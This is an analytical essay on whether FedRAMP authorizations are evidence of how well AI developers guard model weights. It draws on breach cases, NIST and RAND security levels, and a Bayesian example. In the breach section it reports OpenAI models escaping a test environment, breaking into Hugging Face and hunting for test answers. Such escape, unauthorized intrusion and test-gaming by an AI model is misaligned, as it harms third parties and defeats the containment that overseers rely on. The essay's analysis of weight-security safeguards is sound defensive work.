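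At Alder's research cluster, two people must approve every copy of the weights, and the only outside connection carries one megabit per second. A two-terabyte file of weights would take about six months to transfer out. At Birch's, 600 researchers can open the file at any time, and the connection is ten thousand times faster, so a thief with any one of their passwords could copy it out in under half an hour.

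Alder's weights are much more secure than Birch's, although the two federal files are identical and may be entirely true. Since a developer with either research cluster could hold the same authorization, holding it doesn't imply that a developer's research cluster is as secure as Alder's.

The security of a developer's federal service and the security of its model weights probably often go together, because habits spread through a company and the same managers may be responsible for both sets of machines. This is a fair reason to doubt that a company as careless as Birch would do so well on its federal service, but it does not show that one kind of security implies the other. A developer can put its model inside an environment that a more experienced partner has built and had assessed, in which case many of the good results are due to the partner.

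### One developer before and after a theft

The second thought experiment involves only one developer. On Monday its certification is current, an agency's ATO is in force, and nobody has stolen anything. On Tuesday night a thief uses a contractor's account to copy the finished weights from the training cluster. The thief never reaches the federal servers or any agency's documents. On Wednesday the certification and the ATO are unchanged.

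That alone does not settle much, because the federal approval may simply be out of date. A doctor who finds a patient healthy in January was not wrong if the patient falls ill in March, and a new examination would find the illness. So suppose that on Thursday FedRAMP orders a completely new assessment, and the best assessor in the country examines everything in scope. The assessor may well find nothing, because the federal servers, the people who run them and the agency's data are all in the same state as before. The assessor could write an accurate report, and FedRAMP could properly certify the service again, while the thief was running the model in another country.

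After learning of the theft, the official might worry that whoever got into the training cluster could move on to the federal servers, and she might suspend the service until she knew more. She would be right to do so because the risk to her agency would have risen. If investigators established that the thief had no route to the federal service, she could restore it the same afternoon, even though the weights would still be in the thief's hands.

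### Models that anyone can download

Federal approvals already cover models whose weights are public. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock models get FedRAMP High and DoD IL-4/5 approval* (2025) announced a single approval for two Claude models, whose weights Anthropic keeps private, and two of Meta's Llama 3 models, whose weights Meta lets people download. Meta's Molly Montgomery called the Llama models "open source" in a press release quoted by Washington Technology. The June 2026 notice describes both OpenAI's closed GPT models and its GPT OSS models, whose weights OpenAI has published, as "FedRAMP High".

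In Amazon's notice, "FedRAMP High" is about whether agencies can use the models on Amazon's government servers. If it meant that the weights were well guarded, the notice would make no sense, because half of the OpenAI models it names have weights that aren't secret. One could reply that the approval means different things for the two kinds of model, but the notice uses one phrase for both and offers no basis for reading it in two ways.

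### Is this a category mistake?

The English philosopher Gilbert Ryle made the idea of a category mistake famous in *The Concept of Mind* (1949). In his best-known example, a visitor to Oxford is shown the colleges, libraries, playing fields and offices, and then asks where the university is. The visitor expects one more building, but the university is the way everything he has seen is organized. Ryle thought philosophers since Descartes had made a similar mistake by treating the mind as a thing alongside the body.

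Ryle's earlier paper "Categories" (1938) suggests that two expressions belong to different categories if one completes a sentence sensibly and the other turns it into nonsense. "Socrates is in bed" makes sense and "Saturday is in bed" does not, so a person and a day of the week belong to different categories. This test works quite well on federal approvals. "The assessor's finding is false" makes sense, but "The authorization is false" does not, unless it means that someone forged the letter.

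Ryle's test is less reliable than it looks. In 1953, J. J. C. Smart pointed out that "the seat of the chair is hard" makes sense and "the seat of the bed is hard" does not. By Ryle's test, chairs and beds would then belong to different categories, which seems to make category differences far too easy to find. One odd sentence is therefore weak evidence of an important difference. A better reason to distinguish an ATO, which is a decision, from a finding is that people challenge the two in different ways. An engineer can refute the finding that a lock works by picking the lock. No experiment can refute the decision to use the building, although the engineer's result may persuade the official to change it.

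More recently, Ofra Magidor argued in *Category Mistakes* (2013) that sentences like "Saturday is in bed" are meaningful but sound wrong because they presuppose something false. By the same reasoning, someone who says "the government's authorization was right about the weights" presupposes that the official made a claim about the weights, which is usually false.

A reader who treats an ATO as a finding rather than a decision can fairly be said to make a category error. Someone else might cite an ATO in a discussion of weight security because an official probably examined the company closely before signing, and a company that passes such scrutiny is probably careful elsewhere. This inference may be poor, but it isn't a category error, because the person knows that the ATO is a decision and is drawing a conclusion from it, as one might guess that a borrower is solvent because a bank lent them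 money.

The label "category error" fits a FedRAMP certification less well. The statute calls it a "certification", and to certify something is to state that it is so. "This service completed FedRAMP's process" can be true or false, just as "these weights are secure" can, so the two statements are of the same logical kind but about different things. A reader who cites the first as proof of the second makes a simpler mistake, like the owner of two cars who shows the inspection certificate for one to prove that the other's brakes work.

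The term "category error" fits better when people apply the certification to a model. Only a cloud service can go through FedRAMP's process, so "the model is FedRAMP High" gives the model a status that only a service can have. Anthropic corrects this mistake in its answer about software components. Often the phrase is only shorthand, and Amazon's notices make the meaning clear by adding that the approval applies "within Amazon Bedrock". Without that qualifier, readers may think the approval covers the weights wherever they are.

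The label "category error" therefore covers two mistakes that need different corrections. Readers who mistake an ATO for a finding need to learn what the official did in granting it. Others understand what kind of thing a certification is but assume that one for the federal service covers the whole company, so they need to know what its boundary includes.

Neither error shows that a federal approval is worthless as evidence. The story of Alder and Birch shows that a developer can have the approval and still guard its weights badly, but it doesn't show how many developers are like Birch. Similarly, normal blood pressure doesn't rule out cancer, but a doctor would still want to know it. Whether a federal approval gives an outsider useful evidence about weight security depends on how often the developers that obtain one also protect their other copies of the weights.

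## Breaches at vendors that held federal authorizations

Alder and Birch are invented, but real vendors have lost their own secrets while holding FedRAMP authorizations. The closest older counterpart to model weights is source code, the text that programmers write and computers turn into a running service. The vendor owns it, it normally contains no agency documents, and a thief who copies it leaves the original in place. The table compares two thefts of source code with the theft of a signing key and an incident at OpenAI that involved no theft of weights.

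| Incident | What happened | Inside the federal boundary? | Federal data | The authorization afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Okta, 2022 | Someone copied source code | Probably not | Unaffected, according to Okta | Okta gained a higher one |
| Microsoft, 2023 | Hackers used a stolen signing key to read mail | The mail was, the key may not have been | Hackers copied it | No reported change |
| Microsoft, disclosed in 2024 | Hackers got into corporate mail and source code | Apparently not | Unclear | No reported change |
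| OpenAI, 2026 | Its models broke into another company | Apparently not | No reported loss from the federal service | Still certified in late November |

Some of the entries are inferences, because vendors and investigators rarely say where the boundary of a federal assessment lay.

### Okta's source code

Okta sells login services that agencies use to control who can access their systems. According to Okta's *FedRAMP High* (2022), the company received its first Moderate authorization in 2017 and more than 160 others by March 2022. Okta was then seeking authorization at the High level, which it called "the ultimate assurance for federal agencies".

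In early December 2022 GitHub, a site where companies store code, warned Okta about suspicious access to Okta's files there. Okta (2022) concluded that someone had copied the source code of Workforce Identity Cloud, its product for employees' logins. It found no unauthorized access to the service or to customers' data and reported no impact on any customer, "including any HIPAA, FedRAMP or DoD customers" (customers in health care, civilian government and defense).

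Okta said it doesn't rely on the secrecy of its source code to keep its services secure. This is good engineering practice, because a company can replace a stolen password in minutes but can't rewrite all its software whenever someone reads it. After the theft, Okta changed its GitHub credentials and checked recent changes to the code for tampering. These steps protected its customers but could not make the code secret again. An assessor applying FedRAMP's current two-part test would make a similar distinction between tampering and copying, since altered code could damage agencies' data while copied code ordinarily would not.

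The claim of no impact is Okta's own, and the company had already revised its account of another incident that year. In March, after a criminal group called Lapsus$ claimed to have accessed its systems, Okta (2022) described a January attempt to take over the account of a contractor's support engineer. It said then, too, that FedRAMP customers were unaffected. According to The Record's *GitHub incident allowed attacker to copy Okta's source code*, Okta's security chief first said the company had "not been breached". Okta then put the number of affected customers at 366, and later said that the intruders had breached only two. The security chief apologized. In September, someone also took source code from Auth0, another Okta product. This history is a reason to want outside confirmation of the December statement, though it doesn't show that the statement was wrong.

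Okta announced a High authorization for a separate government product on March 28, 2023, about three months after disclosing the theft. The company said it had more than 200 authorizations in the FedRAMP Marketplace by then (Okta, 2023), so the thefts had apparently not driven many federal customers away.

Okta obtained a High authorization while a stranger had a copy of its code, which is fairly close to the thought experiment in which FedRAMP properly recertifies a developer after a theft. The match isn't exact, because Okta had been seeking the authorization since at least the previous March, and much of the assessment may have taken place before the theft. The reviewers may also have asked about the stolen code and accepted Okta's explanation that keeping the code secret did not matter to customers.

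### The signing key that opened government mail

In May and June 2023, hackers read the email of 22 organizations and more than 500 individuals, including the U.S. commerce secretary and the U.S. ambassador to China. They downloaded about 60,000 messages from the State Department alone. The hackers had obtained a Microsoft signing key and used it to forge access tokens for other people's mailboxes. The fullest public account is the Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024), which linked the hackers to China. The board was a panel of federal officials and private experts that investigated major cyber incidents.

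Much of this mail was in Government Community Cloud (GCC), the cheaper counterpart to GCC High. ProPublica's *Federal Cyber Experts Thought Microsoft’s Cloud Was “a Pile of Shit”* (2026) reports that FedRAMP had already authorized GCC when the hackers got into it.

It is harder to say whether the key was inside the federal boundary. Microsoft created it in 2016 for consumer accounts, and it should not have opened any government mailbox. The company planned to retire it in March 2021 but never did. Staff replaced such keys by hand until 2021, when a replacement contributed to a major outage and Microsoft stopped replacing them. A mistake in the software that checked passes also let consumer keys open business and government mail. Microsoft did not know about the mistake, so it would have had little reason to include the consumer key in a federal assessment. Under FedRAMP's present test, the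 key belongs in scope because of what it could open, but a provider can apply that test only to connections it knows about.

The State Department, not Microsoft, discovered the intrusion. Its analysts had written their own alert for unusual access to mailboxes, called "Big Yellow Taxi". The alert relied on a log that Microsoft supplied only to customers with a premium license, which few of the other victims had. The Commerce Department lacked that license and learned of the intrusion from Microsoft on June 23. Later records showed that the hackers had been reading its mail since June 6. Both departments used Microsoft's mail service, but they differed in what they had bought and what they monitored, and a provider's authorization does not show such differences.

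Microsoft investigated 46 hypotheses about the theft of the key but, by the end of the review, still did not know how or when it had happened. In September 2023 it announced that the key had probably leaked in a crash dump, a copy of a program's memory saved when the program fails. Microsoft soon realized it had no evidence of a dump containing the key but did not correct the announcement until March 2024. It also suspected, without direct evidence, that the theft was linked to a 2021 intrusion into its corporate network, which began with the compromised device of an engineer at a company it had bought. If that suspicion is right, the key leaked through a part of the company that a federal assessor may have had no reason to examine.

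The Cyber Safety Review Board concluded that the intrusion was preventable and that Microsoft's security culture was "inadequate", partly because other large cloud providers had safeguards that Microsoft lacked. Google, for example, had automated the replacement of keys where possible, and Amazon gave customers separate keys for each user or role, so one stolen key would give access to much less. Amazon and Microsoft both sell cloud services with federal approval, so a reader could not have told from that approval alone which company guarded its keys better.

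The panel also found that federal rules did not consistently require good practice in managing keys or issuing passes. Microsoft might therefore have met every requirement FedRAMP checked and still lost the key. The panel recommended that FedRAMP reexamine older authorizations for widely used services, convene experts for special reviews in high-impact situations, and require providers to give customers better access logs at no extra cost. It also encouraged NIST to keep updating its safeguards in response to incidents.

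Neither the panel nor ProPublica reports that GCC lost its authorization. The most visible consequence was for GCC High. The White House's chief information security officer asked FedRAMP for a briefing, and FedRAMP's interim director, Brian Conrad, concluded that he had to hold every provider to the same standards and that the White House would support him. Within months he ended the review of GCC High. FedRAMP later restarted the review and approved GCC High.

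This incident makes it hard to separate a vendor's secrets entirely from an agency's data. The key was the agencies' concern as well as Microsoft's, so officials have good reason to ask how a vendor guards secrets that could expose their data. Weights are less closely connected to agency data than a signing key is, but a developer could misjudge that connection, as Microsoft did with its key. If engineers had stored passwords for the federal service with the weights, someone who stole the weights could also gain access to agencies' documents.

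### Microsoft's corporate mail and source code

In January 2024 Microsoft disclosed that another group of hackers had read highly sensitive mail in its corporate accounts. The U.S. government has attributed this group to Russia's foreign intelligence service. In March Microsoft said the hackers had also reached some of its source code and internal systems. The Cyber Safety Review Board did not investigate the intrusion but called it further evidence that Microsoft had not yet given security enough priority.

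The corporate mail system served Microsoft's own staff, so it was apparently outside the boundary of the services that agencies used. But officials write to their suppliers, whose mailboxes may well hold messages about contracts, faults and earlier break-ins. An intruder could read these messages without accessing the authorized service.

Source code can also help a thief attack a vendor's customers later. The panel described a group that broke into Google and other companies in 2009. The group wanted to know where the source code for account logins was, which engineers worked on it and how the companies managed their keys. Google linked at least one entity tied to the 2023 mail hackers to that earlier group. The theft of code may therefore be an early stage of an attack on customers' data, even if no customer has lost anything yet. Okta's statement warrants some caution for the same reason,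 although Okta partly answers the concern by saying that it does not rely on secrecy.

FedRAMP approved GCC High eleven months after Microsoft disclosed this intrusion. Nothing in ProPublica's account suggests that the theft of source code affected the decision.

### OpenAI's models and Hugging Face

The July 2026 incident was different because the vendor's own models carried out the breach. OpenAI had switched off some of the usual safeguards on several models to test how well they could attack computers. The models left the test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on July 16, and OpenAI acknowledged on July 21 that its models had caused it, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says AI models went rogue during testing, triggering ‘unprecedented’ breach*.

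Nextgov/FCW's *After Hugging Face breach, FedRAMP chief tells slow-to-patch vendors to stay out* (2026) reports that the models in the Hugging Face breach were searching for the answers to their test and reached a limited number of internal datasets and some login credentials. MeriTalk adds that Hugging Face contained the activity before it compromised customers' data.

The incident mainly concerns OpenAI's ability to keep a running model inside a test environment. Nobody stole OpenAI's weights, so the incident is not direct evidence of how well the company guards them against thieves. A research network that a model can leave might also let a thief take files out, but this failure does not establish that.

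The test took place in a research environment, and none of these reports mentions any effect on the federal versions of ChatGPT, so FedRAMP's reporting duty, which depends on harm to federal customer data, probably did not apply. OpenAI did inform law enforcement and other government authorities, according to a spokesperson cited in Business Standard's *OpenAI models carry out hack in hours that may usually take weeks*.

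On September 25, OpenAI announced that it had notified dozens of outside organizations about unexpected activity by its models during training and testing. MeriTalk's *OpenAI Notifies Dozens of Third Parties About 'Misaligned' AI Model Activity* cites newspaper reports that these included the Departments of Commerce and Education and the Securities and Exchange Commission. The notices covered cases in which models might have bypassed security controls, made a website less available or otherwise affected it. OpenAI did not say publicly what happened at each organization. A developer's research can evidently affect agencies that run websites, even if the documents they uploaded to its federal service stay safe.

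### The FedRAMP director's warning

On July 23, two days after OpenAI's disclosure, FedRAMP director Pete Waterman told an industry conference in Washington, "I don't want you in the federal marketplace." According to Nextgov/FCW, he meant companies that say they lack the resources to deal within days with known flaws that attackers can reach over the internet, not OpenAI. He cited the Hugging Face incident as evidence that defenders now have less time. Under its rules, FedRAMP expects providers to start reducing the risk from the most serious flaws of this kind within two or four days, depending on the possible harm.

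Waterman announced no enforcement action. A later Nextgov/FCW article about OpenAI's new models repeated his remark and presented it as advice to AI developers about security during development and testing. Readers who saw the remark only there could easily have missed that he was complaining about slow repairs.

GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack, was already available to federal customers, and the Department of Health and Human Services received it in late July, around the time of Waterman's speech. In late November, FedRAMP still listed OpenAI's service as certified. Neither FedRAMP nor any agency appears to have taken public action against OpenAI over the incident. Doubleday reports in *FedRAMP pushes new cyber vulnerability rules to keep pace with AI* that FedRAMP has been requiring certified services to adopt new practices for handling vulnerabilities. That requirement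 applies to every provider and is not a judgment about OpenAI.

FedRAMP may have left the listing unchanged because it decided that the incident was outside what it had certified, because it questioned OpenAI privately and accepted the answers, or because it had too few people to investigate. ProPublica reported in March that the program had about two dozen employees and an annual budget of $10 million, its lowest in a decade. The listing is therefore weak evidence that anyone at FedRAMP examined OpenAI's test environment, let alone approved of it.

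### How much a few cases can show

Okta and Microsoft both lost secrets of their own while they held federal authorizations, so an authorization does not guarantee that a vendor's secrets are safe. These incidents do not show how often authorized vendors fail, because the table includes only vendors that had breaches.

Suppose that over five years, 10 of 500 authorized vendors lose valuable secrets, and 40 of 500 otherwise similar vendors without authorizations do. An authorization would then be a good sign, despite the breaches at ten authorized vendors. If the numbers were reversed, it would be a bad sign, but news stories about individual breaches at authorized vendors could read much the same in both cases.

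Finding authorized and unauthorized vendors that are otherwise similar would also be difficult. Spies are interested in Microsoft partly because governments use its products, so authorized vendors may face more capable attackers than other companies. They could have more breaches despite better defenses.

The count of known thefts is also incomplete, because vendors don't always detect thefts themselves. Microsoft learned about its stolen key from a customer, and Okta learned about its copied code from GitHub. A developer might get no such warning if someone copied its weights.

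## When an authorization is partly informative about weight security

Breach counts can't yet show whether federally authorized AI developers guard their weights better than other developers do. Another approach is to compare safeguards. A developer's authorization is some evidence about the security of its laboratory if the laboratory uses the same safeguards that the federal assessor examined, and if those safeguards would also hinder someone trying to steal the weights.

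### Federal safeguards against a thief

NIST's catalog of safeguards, Special Publication 800-53, contains hundreds of controls, along with enhancements that make them stricter. NIST's *Control Baselines for Information Systems and Organizations* lists which belong to the low, moderate and high baselines, and organizations can add others as needed. The last column of the table is a judgment of how far each safeguard would hinder theft if the developer applied it everywhere it keeps weights, though a certification covers only the places inside the assessment boundary.

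| Safeguard | What it requires | Baselines | Effect on theft of weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least privilege (AC-6) | Give people and programs only the access their work needs | Moderate, high | Large if few jobs involve reading the weights, small if hundreds do |
| Information flow enforcement (AC-4) | Control where data may travel within and between systems | Moderate, high | Large if the rules single out the weights |
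| Boundary protection (SC-7) | Monitor and control traffic at the system's edges | All; from moderate up, block any traffic nobody has specifically allowed | Moderate, because a thief may find an allowed connection |
| Exfiltration prevention (SC-7(10)) | Stop data from leaving without permission, and test the defenses | None | Large |
| Encryption at rest (SC-28(1)) | Encrypt chosen information in storage | Moderate, high | Large against theft of a drive, small against a stolen account that can decrypt the file |
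| Log review (AU-6) | Search activity records for signs of misuse | All | Small to moderate, because the file may be gone before anyone looks |
| Monitoring for atypical account use (AC-2(12)) | Watch for accounts that behave strangely | High | Moderate; it might catch an account that suddenly copies terabytes |
| Personnel screening (PS-3) | Check people before giving them access | All | Small against someone whom a spy recruits later |
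| Supply chain controls (SR-3) | Find and correct weaknesses in how suppliers provide parts and software | All | Moderate against tampered equipment, none against most insiders |
| Penetration testing (CA-8) | Have testers attack the system | High | Large if the testers try to take the weights |

FedRAMP's Rev5 requirements have gone beyond NIST's baselines in places, by including penetration testing below the high level and exfiltration prevention at the high level. OpenAI's 20x certification is based on Key Security Indicators instead of these requirements, so the comparison is less exact for its service.

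How much an authorization tells us about weight security depends largely on the details of its controls. NIST leaves blanks in many controls, such as which information to encrypt or how often to review the logs. FedRAMP used to fill in many of these blanks for Rev5 providers, but in 2026 it removed most of its values and told providers to choose their own. A developer might therefore satisfy the encryption control by encrypting agencies' uploads while leaving its weights unencrypted.

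NIST's three baselines all omit some safeguards that would help a good deal. These include dual authorization, which requires two people to approve a sensitive action such as copying the weights, and red-team exercises, in which testers imitate a real adversary. The moderate and high baselines require an organization to document where it keeps certain information. If the developer includes its weights in that documentation, it will at least know how many copies it has, but this control doesn't require it to delete any.

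NIST also says that its baselines do not assume an organization faces insider threats or "advanced persistent threats", its term for skilled attackers who pursue a target over a long period. Organizations that do face them will probably need additional controls. The baselines offer some help against insiders, since even the low one includes training on recognizing them. But a developer could apply the high baseline to every machine it owns and still be unprepared for a foreign intelligence service, which may be the attacker that most wants its weights.

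Even so, guidance for AI developers treats these baselines as a reasonable starting point. The *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (2025) recommends that developers protect unreleased weights with NIST's Cybersecurity Framework or a rough equivalent, such as the high baseline. It cites the control on stored information by number.

### Measures designed for weights

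*Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) defines five levels of weight security, SL1 to SL5, by the attackers that a system could probably stop. Each level adds measures to those of the level below. RAND interviewed 32 experts for the report, including security staff at AI companies and in government.

| Level | Attackers | Examples of measures for the weights |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Encryption in storage, a log of who opened the file |
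| SL2 | Professionals who make a moderate or untargeted effort | All copies on a limited number of monitored systems |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Access only through software that makes copying difficult, approval by several people |
| SL4 | Leading state groups in their standard operations | Hardware limits on outgoing data, encryption while the model runs |
| SL5 | The most capable states in their top-priority operations | Storage on a completely isolated network |

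On this scale, SL3 includes the measures in NIST Special Publication 800-171, which covers sensitive government information on contractors' systems, or an equivalent. SL4 adds about forty measures, including compliance with the FedRAMP High standards. Because RAND's scale is about securing the weights, a developer would presumably have to meet those standards on the systems that hold the weights, and a certificate for a separate federal service wouldn't be enough.

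RAND's measures differ most clearly from the federal controls on the number of copies of the weights. RAND makes centralizing the weights a critical part of SL2 because many other forms of security and control depend on it. It also warns that less secure copies can undo an otherwise comprehensive defense. In *Security*, a talk on data centers and model weights, the speaker says that developers sometimes still keep weights on researchers' own hardware and laptops, but that this will probably become less common. Least privilege may reduce the number of people who can open a copy, but no control in the table limits the number of copies.

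Boundary protection mainly controls where traffic may go, while RAND's SL4 also limits how much data can leave, using hardware that an intruder can't reprogram. This works because weights are so much larger than anything the model writes. A 500-word answer takes up about three kilobytes, so a two-terabyte file of weights is as large as roughly 670 million such answers. A connection can therefore carry a great many answers and still be too slow for stealing the weights. Anthropic announced in May 2025 that it was limiting outbound bandwidth from the systems that hold its weights and requiring two people to authorize access to them. Microsoft's 2026 framework describes future physical limits for its most dangerous models. Some of the experts RAND consulted considered limits on outgoing data extremely useful and cheap, while others thought they were ineffective and would badly disrupt legitimate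 work.

Encryption at rest also leaves a gap, because an ordinary server must decrypt the weights before it can use them. An intruder who controls the server can then copy them from memory. Confidential computing closes this gap by having the chip decrypt the weights only inside a protected area that the rest of the machine can't read. RAND's experts agreed overwhelmingly that this was the right next step, but in mid-2024 RAND judged it too immature for everyday use. It still has weaknesses. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) reports that the protected memory in Nvidia's Blackwell chips depends on the server's main processor, and that commercial products don't claim to withstand physical attacks. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, proposes dedicated hardware for uses where existing protection is insufficient, such as highly sensitive national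 security work.

RAND's scale also covers theft by employees. SL3 calls for an insider threat program, and SL4 adds occasional tests of employees' integrity. The experts disagreed about how many people should have access to the weights. Some insisted on a few dozen at most, while others thought such a drastic cut was unnecessary.

RAND based these levels on what experts expect to work, not on breach statistics, and its experts agreed less about the higher levels. On the top two, some thought SL3 measures would already stop everyone, while others thought nothing would seriously hinder the most capable states. A developer's claim to meet SL4 is therefore less settled than a claim to meet SL2.

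### Changes to the scale since 2024

RAND wrote in 2024 that SL5 was not yet achievable. In March 2026 Thiergart and colleagues published a first draft of a standard for reaching it, on behalf of a nonprofit task force that includes security engineers from leading AI companies. They want developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029. They assume an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, several years and up to $1 billion.

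The draft standard would place the weights in "weight enclaves", isolated areas within a network that has no connection to the outside world. Each enclave would occupy a single building, and a physical limit on outgoing data would protect the weights even if every other defense failed. Staff would have to carry larger amounts of data out on encrypted drives, which might make it impossible to train one model across several sites. The task force isn't sure that a private company can vet its employees well enough without the government's help.

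The task force wrote its standard as an overlay, a set of additions and changes to NIST's catalog. It expects SL5 to also require most of the controls in existing high-security baselines, and it plans to map the requirements of FedRAMP High, among others, onto its own. If the task force is right, a developer that already follows the high baseline in its laboratory has done some of the work it would need for SL5, but it still has to do the hardest and slowest parts.

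*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (July 2026) extends RAND's approach from model weights to the techniques that make models better. It identifies 44 ways to steal these techniques and proposes five more security levels. An engineer can give away some of the techniques in a short conversation, which no limit on bandwidth would prevent. A rival might then build a similar model without stealing any weights.

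In a draft outline from January 2026, NIST (2026) started with a system that already has the moderate baseline and added safeguards for predictive AI, which is a different kind of AI from the chat models that agencies buy. *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026), a law firm's alert, describes NIST's July draft on AI data centers as an analysis of threats and security gaps in the facilities that train and run models. If FedRAMP eventually adopts work of this kind, its assessments could reveal more about the security of model weights than they do now.

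### Conditions that make an authorization more informative

The most important condition is that the federal service and the research systems share safeguards. Suppose a developer uses one login system, one team of administrators and one monitoring center for both. An assessor who tests the login system for the federal service is also testing the one that protects the research cluster. If the assessor finds that former employees lose access within an hour, the same is probably true on the research cluster. The inference is weaker for anything the developer sets separately on each system, such as who may open a particular folder.

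How much an outsider can learn about the developer from an assessment also depends on who runs the assessed service. The results reflect the skill of the developer's own staff if the developer operates its own federal service, but most of them reflect the cloud company's skill if a cloud company hosts the model for agencies. An outsider might still learn something about the developer from the cloud company's results if the developer trains its models on that company's machines, but the cloud company can't stop the developer's employees from copying weights to a laptop.

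A higher certification class helps somewhat, since a Class D package should give a reader more information than a Class B one. For Rev5 services, FedRAMP's requirements at the high level have also included exfiltration prevention, one of the safeguards that would most hinder a thief. Class A offers little information, and FedRAMP advises agencies not to authorize a Class A service for more than 12 months unless the provider is seeking a higher class.

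Finally, the assessment should be recent, and the reader should be able to see it. AI developers expand quickly, and a company that has doubled its staff and opened two data centers since the assessment may no longer resemble the one the assessor visited. The reader needs access to the package to check the boundary, the test results and the weaknesses the provider has accepted, because the Marketplace listing doesn't show them.

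If the developer runs its federal service in a separate enclave, with its own logins and administrators and perhaps in a partner's data center, an outsider can learn almost nothing from the authorization about the security of the weights in the laboratory. This separation is often good engineering because it keeps an intruder in the research network away from agencies' documents, and an authorizing official should welcome it. But an assessor learns less about the laboratory's systems as the separation improves.

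### Studies of compliance and security

Organizations have good reason to keep assessments narrow. *Compliance Cautions* (Stevens, Dykstra and colleagues, 2020) cites earlier research on organizations that rebuilt networks and reorganized teams so that fewer systems would be subject to audit. Others prepare for each audit and neglect maintenance until the next one. The retailer Target passed an audit of its payment security in September 2013 and suffered a huge breach that November.

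Stevens and colleagues wanted to know whether an organization could follow a security standard perfectly and still be insecure. Six researchers read three American standards line by line, looking for requirements that would leave a weakness if followed exactly. The standards cover federal tax information, payment cards and the electric grid. The one for tax information draws heavily on NIST's catalog, which makes it the closest of the three to FedRAMP.

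The researchers found 148 problems, including vague instructions, outdated technology and poor protection of sensitive information. Four experts who work with the standards reviewed 49 of these problems. They confirmed 36 from their own experience, called 10 plausible and rejected 3. All four had seen auditors use the standards as literal checklists, which NIST says it never intended.

The confirmation rate of 73 percent probably doesn't apply to all 148 problems, because the researchers prioritized the most serious ones when choosing which to send. The panel of four experts was also small, and the study did not compare breaches at compliant and noncompliant organizations. It shows that full compliance can leave serious weaknesses, but compliant organizations might still be much safer on average.

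In *Above and Beyond*, Stevens, Kokulu and colleagues (2022) studied organizations that add their own security measures because they see gaps in the standards they must follow. Two companies with the same certificate may therefore differ greatly in the measures they add. This is especially important for model weights, because developers have to add protections such as dual authorization and limits on outgoing data themselves.

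Neither study measures how much more often well-defended companies obtain a certificate than badly defended ones. Drawing a conclusion from a certificate requires at least a rough estimate of that.

### An example with invented numbers

Bayes' theorem shows how such an estimate should change a reader's opinion. Call a developer's weights "well guarded" if every copy would probably withstand criminals and insiders, which is roughly RAND's SL3. The likelihood ratio compares how probable a certification is in each case:

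likelihood ratio = P(certified, if well guarded) ÷ P(certified, if not)

The reader starts with odds based on everything else they know and multiplies:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The figures here are invented. Suppose the reader initially thinks there is a 30 percent chance that a developer's weights are well guarded, which gives odds of 0.30 ÷ 0.70, or about 0.43.

The first developer's federal and research systems share their main safeguards. If its weights are well guarded, those safeguards are good and certification comes fairly easily, so we assume a 60 percent chance of certification. If the weights are badly guarded, an assessor will often find the same faults in the federal service, so we assume a 20 percent chance. Certification is therefore three times as likely if the weights are well guarded. Learning that the developer is certified raises the odds that its weights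 are well guarded to about 1.29, which moves the probability from 30 to 56 percent.

A developer with a separate federal enclave can build a good enclave even if its laboratory is careless. Careful companies may still be slightly more likely to win authorization, so this example assumes a 44 percent chance for a careful company and 40 percent for a careless one. The likelihood ratio is then 1.1, and an authorization raises the probability that the company is careful only from 30 to 32 percent.

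Most outsiders don't know which arrangement a developer has. If a quarter of developers share safeguards and the rest use enclaves, and this split doesn't depend on how well they guard their weights, the average chance of certification is 48 percent for developers that guard their weights well and 35 percent for those that don't.

| What the reader learns | Likelihood ratio | Probability that the weights are well guarded |
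|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | None | 30% |
| Certified, with shared safeguards | 3 | 56% |
| Certified, with a separate enclave | 1.1 | 32% |
| Certified, arrangement unknown | About 1.4 | 37% |

With these figures, learning how the developer arranges its systems matters more than learning that it is certified. Readers can substitute their own figures, but certification can have a large effect only if badly guarded weights would make it harder for a company to get certified. Most reasons to expect that no longer apply when the company uses a separate enclave.

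Applying the ratio again for each agency that authorizes the service would be a mistake, because the agencies' officials probably relied on the same package. With three authorizations at a ratio of 3 each, the calculated probability would rise from 30 percent to 92 percent.

The answer also depends on the attacker. Suppose a reader initially gives the weights a 2 percent chance of surviving a determined theft attempt by a leading intelligence service. Even a likelihood ratio of 3 would raise that only to about 6 percent, and 3 is probably too high for safeguards that NIST did not design with such attackers in mind.

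### If a developer loses its certification

Losing a certification can be stronger evidence about weight security than holding one, depending on why it was lost. FedRAMP revokes a provider's certification if the provider fails to keep finding and responding to weaknesses. A developer that repeatedly leaves serious flaws unrepaired in a service the government is watching may well be even slower to repair flaws in a laboratory that no outside assessor visits.

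To continue the invented example, suppose that among developers with shared safeguards, FedRAMP each year revokes the certifications of 1 percent of well-guarded developers and 5 percent of badly guarded ones because of slow repairs. The likelihood ratio is then one-fifth, and a revocation lowers the probability that a developer is well guarded from 56 percent to about 20 percent, which is below the reader's starting estimate of 30 percent. The effect would be smaller for a developer with a separate enclave, since a different team may be responsible for the repairs.

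Other losses reveal much less. A developer may leave the program because it has few federal customers, or because a partner has taken over the government business. Rev5 certifications will stay active until at least the end of 2028, and if FedRAMP then ends them, some providers may drop out because they decide moving to 20x isn't worth the cost. An outsider therefore needs to know why a certification ended before drawing any conclusion about weights.

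### Questions for a developer that cites an authorization

A developer can reasonably refuse to publish some of the answers, since they could help an attacker. It could still give them in confidence to a government, a major customer or an independent assessor, and then say publicly who has seen them.

1. **Which service did FedRAMP certify, and who operates it?** If a partner does, most of the evidence is about the partner.
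2. **How many full copies of your most capable model's weights exist, and how many are inside the assessment boundary?** A developer that can't count its copies probably can't guard them all.
3. **Which logins, administrators and monitoring systems do your federal service and your research cluster share?** The more they share, the more the assessor's results apply to both.
4. **How many people can read the weights, and can any of them make a copy alone?** A federal assessment may never raise the second point, because dual authorization is in none of NIST's baselines.
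5. **How long would it take to send the weights out over your fastest outside connection, and what enforces that limit?** An intruder who takes over a server may be able to switch off a limit set in software.
6. **Do the weights stay encrypted while the model is running?** If so, it is worth asking which chips the developer relies on and whether they resist someone with physical access.
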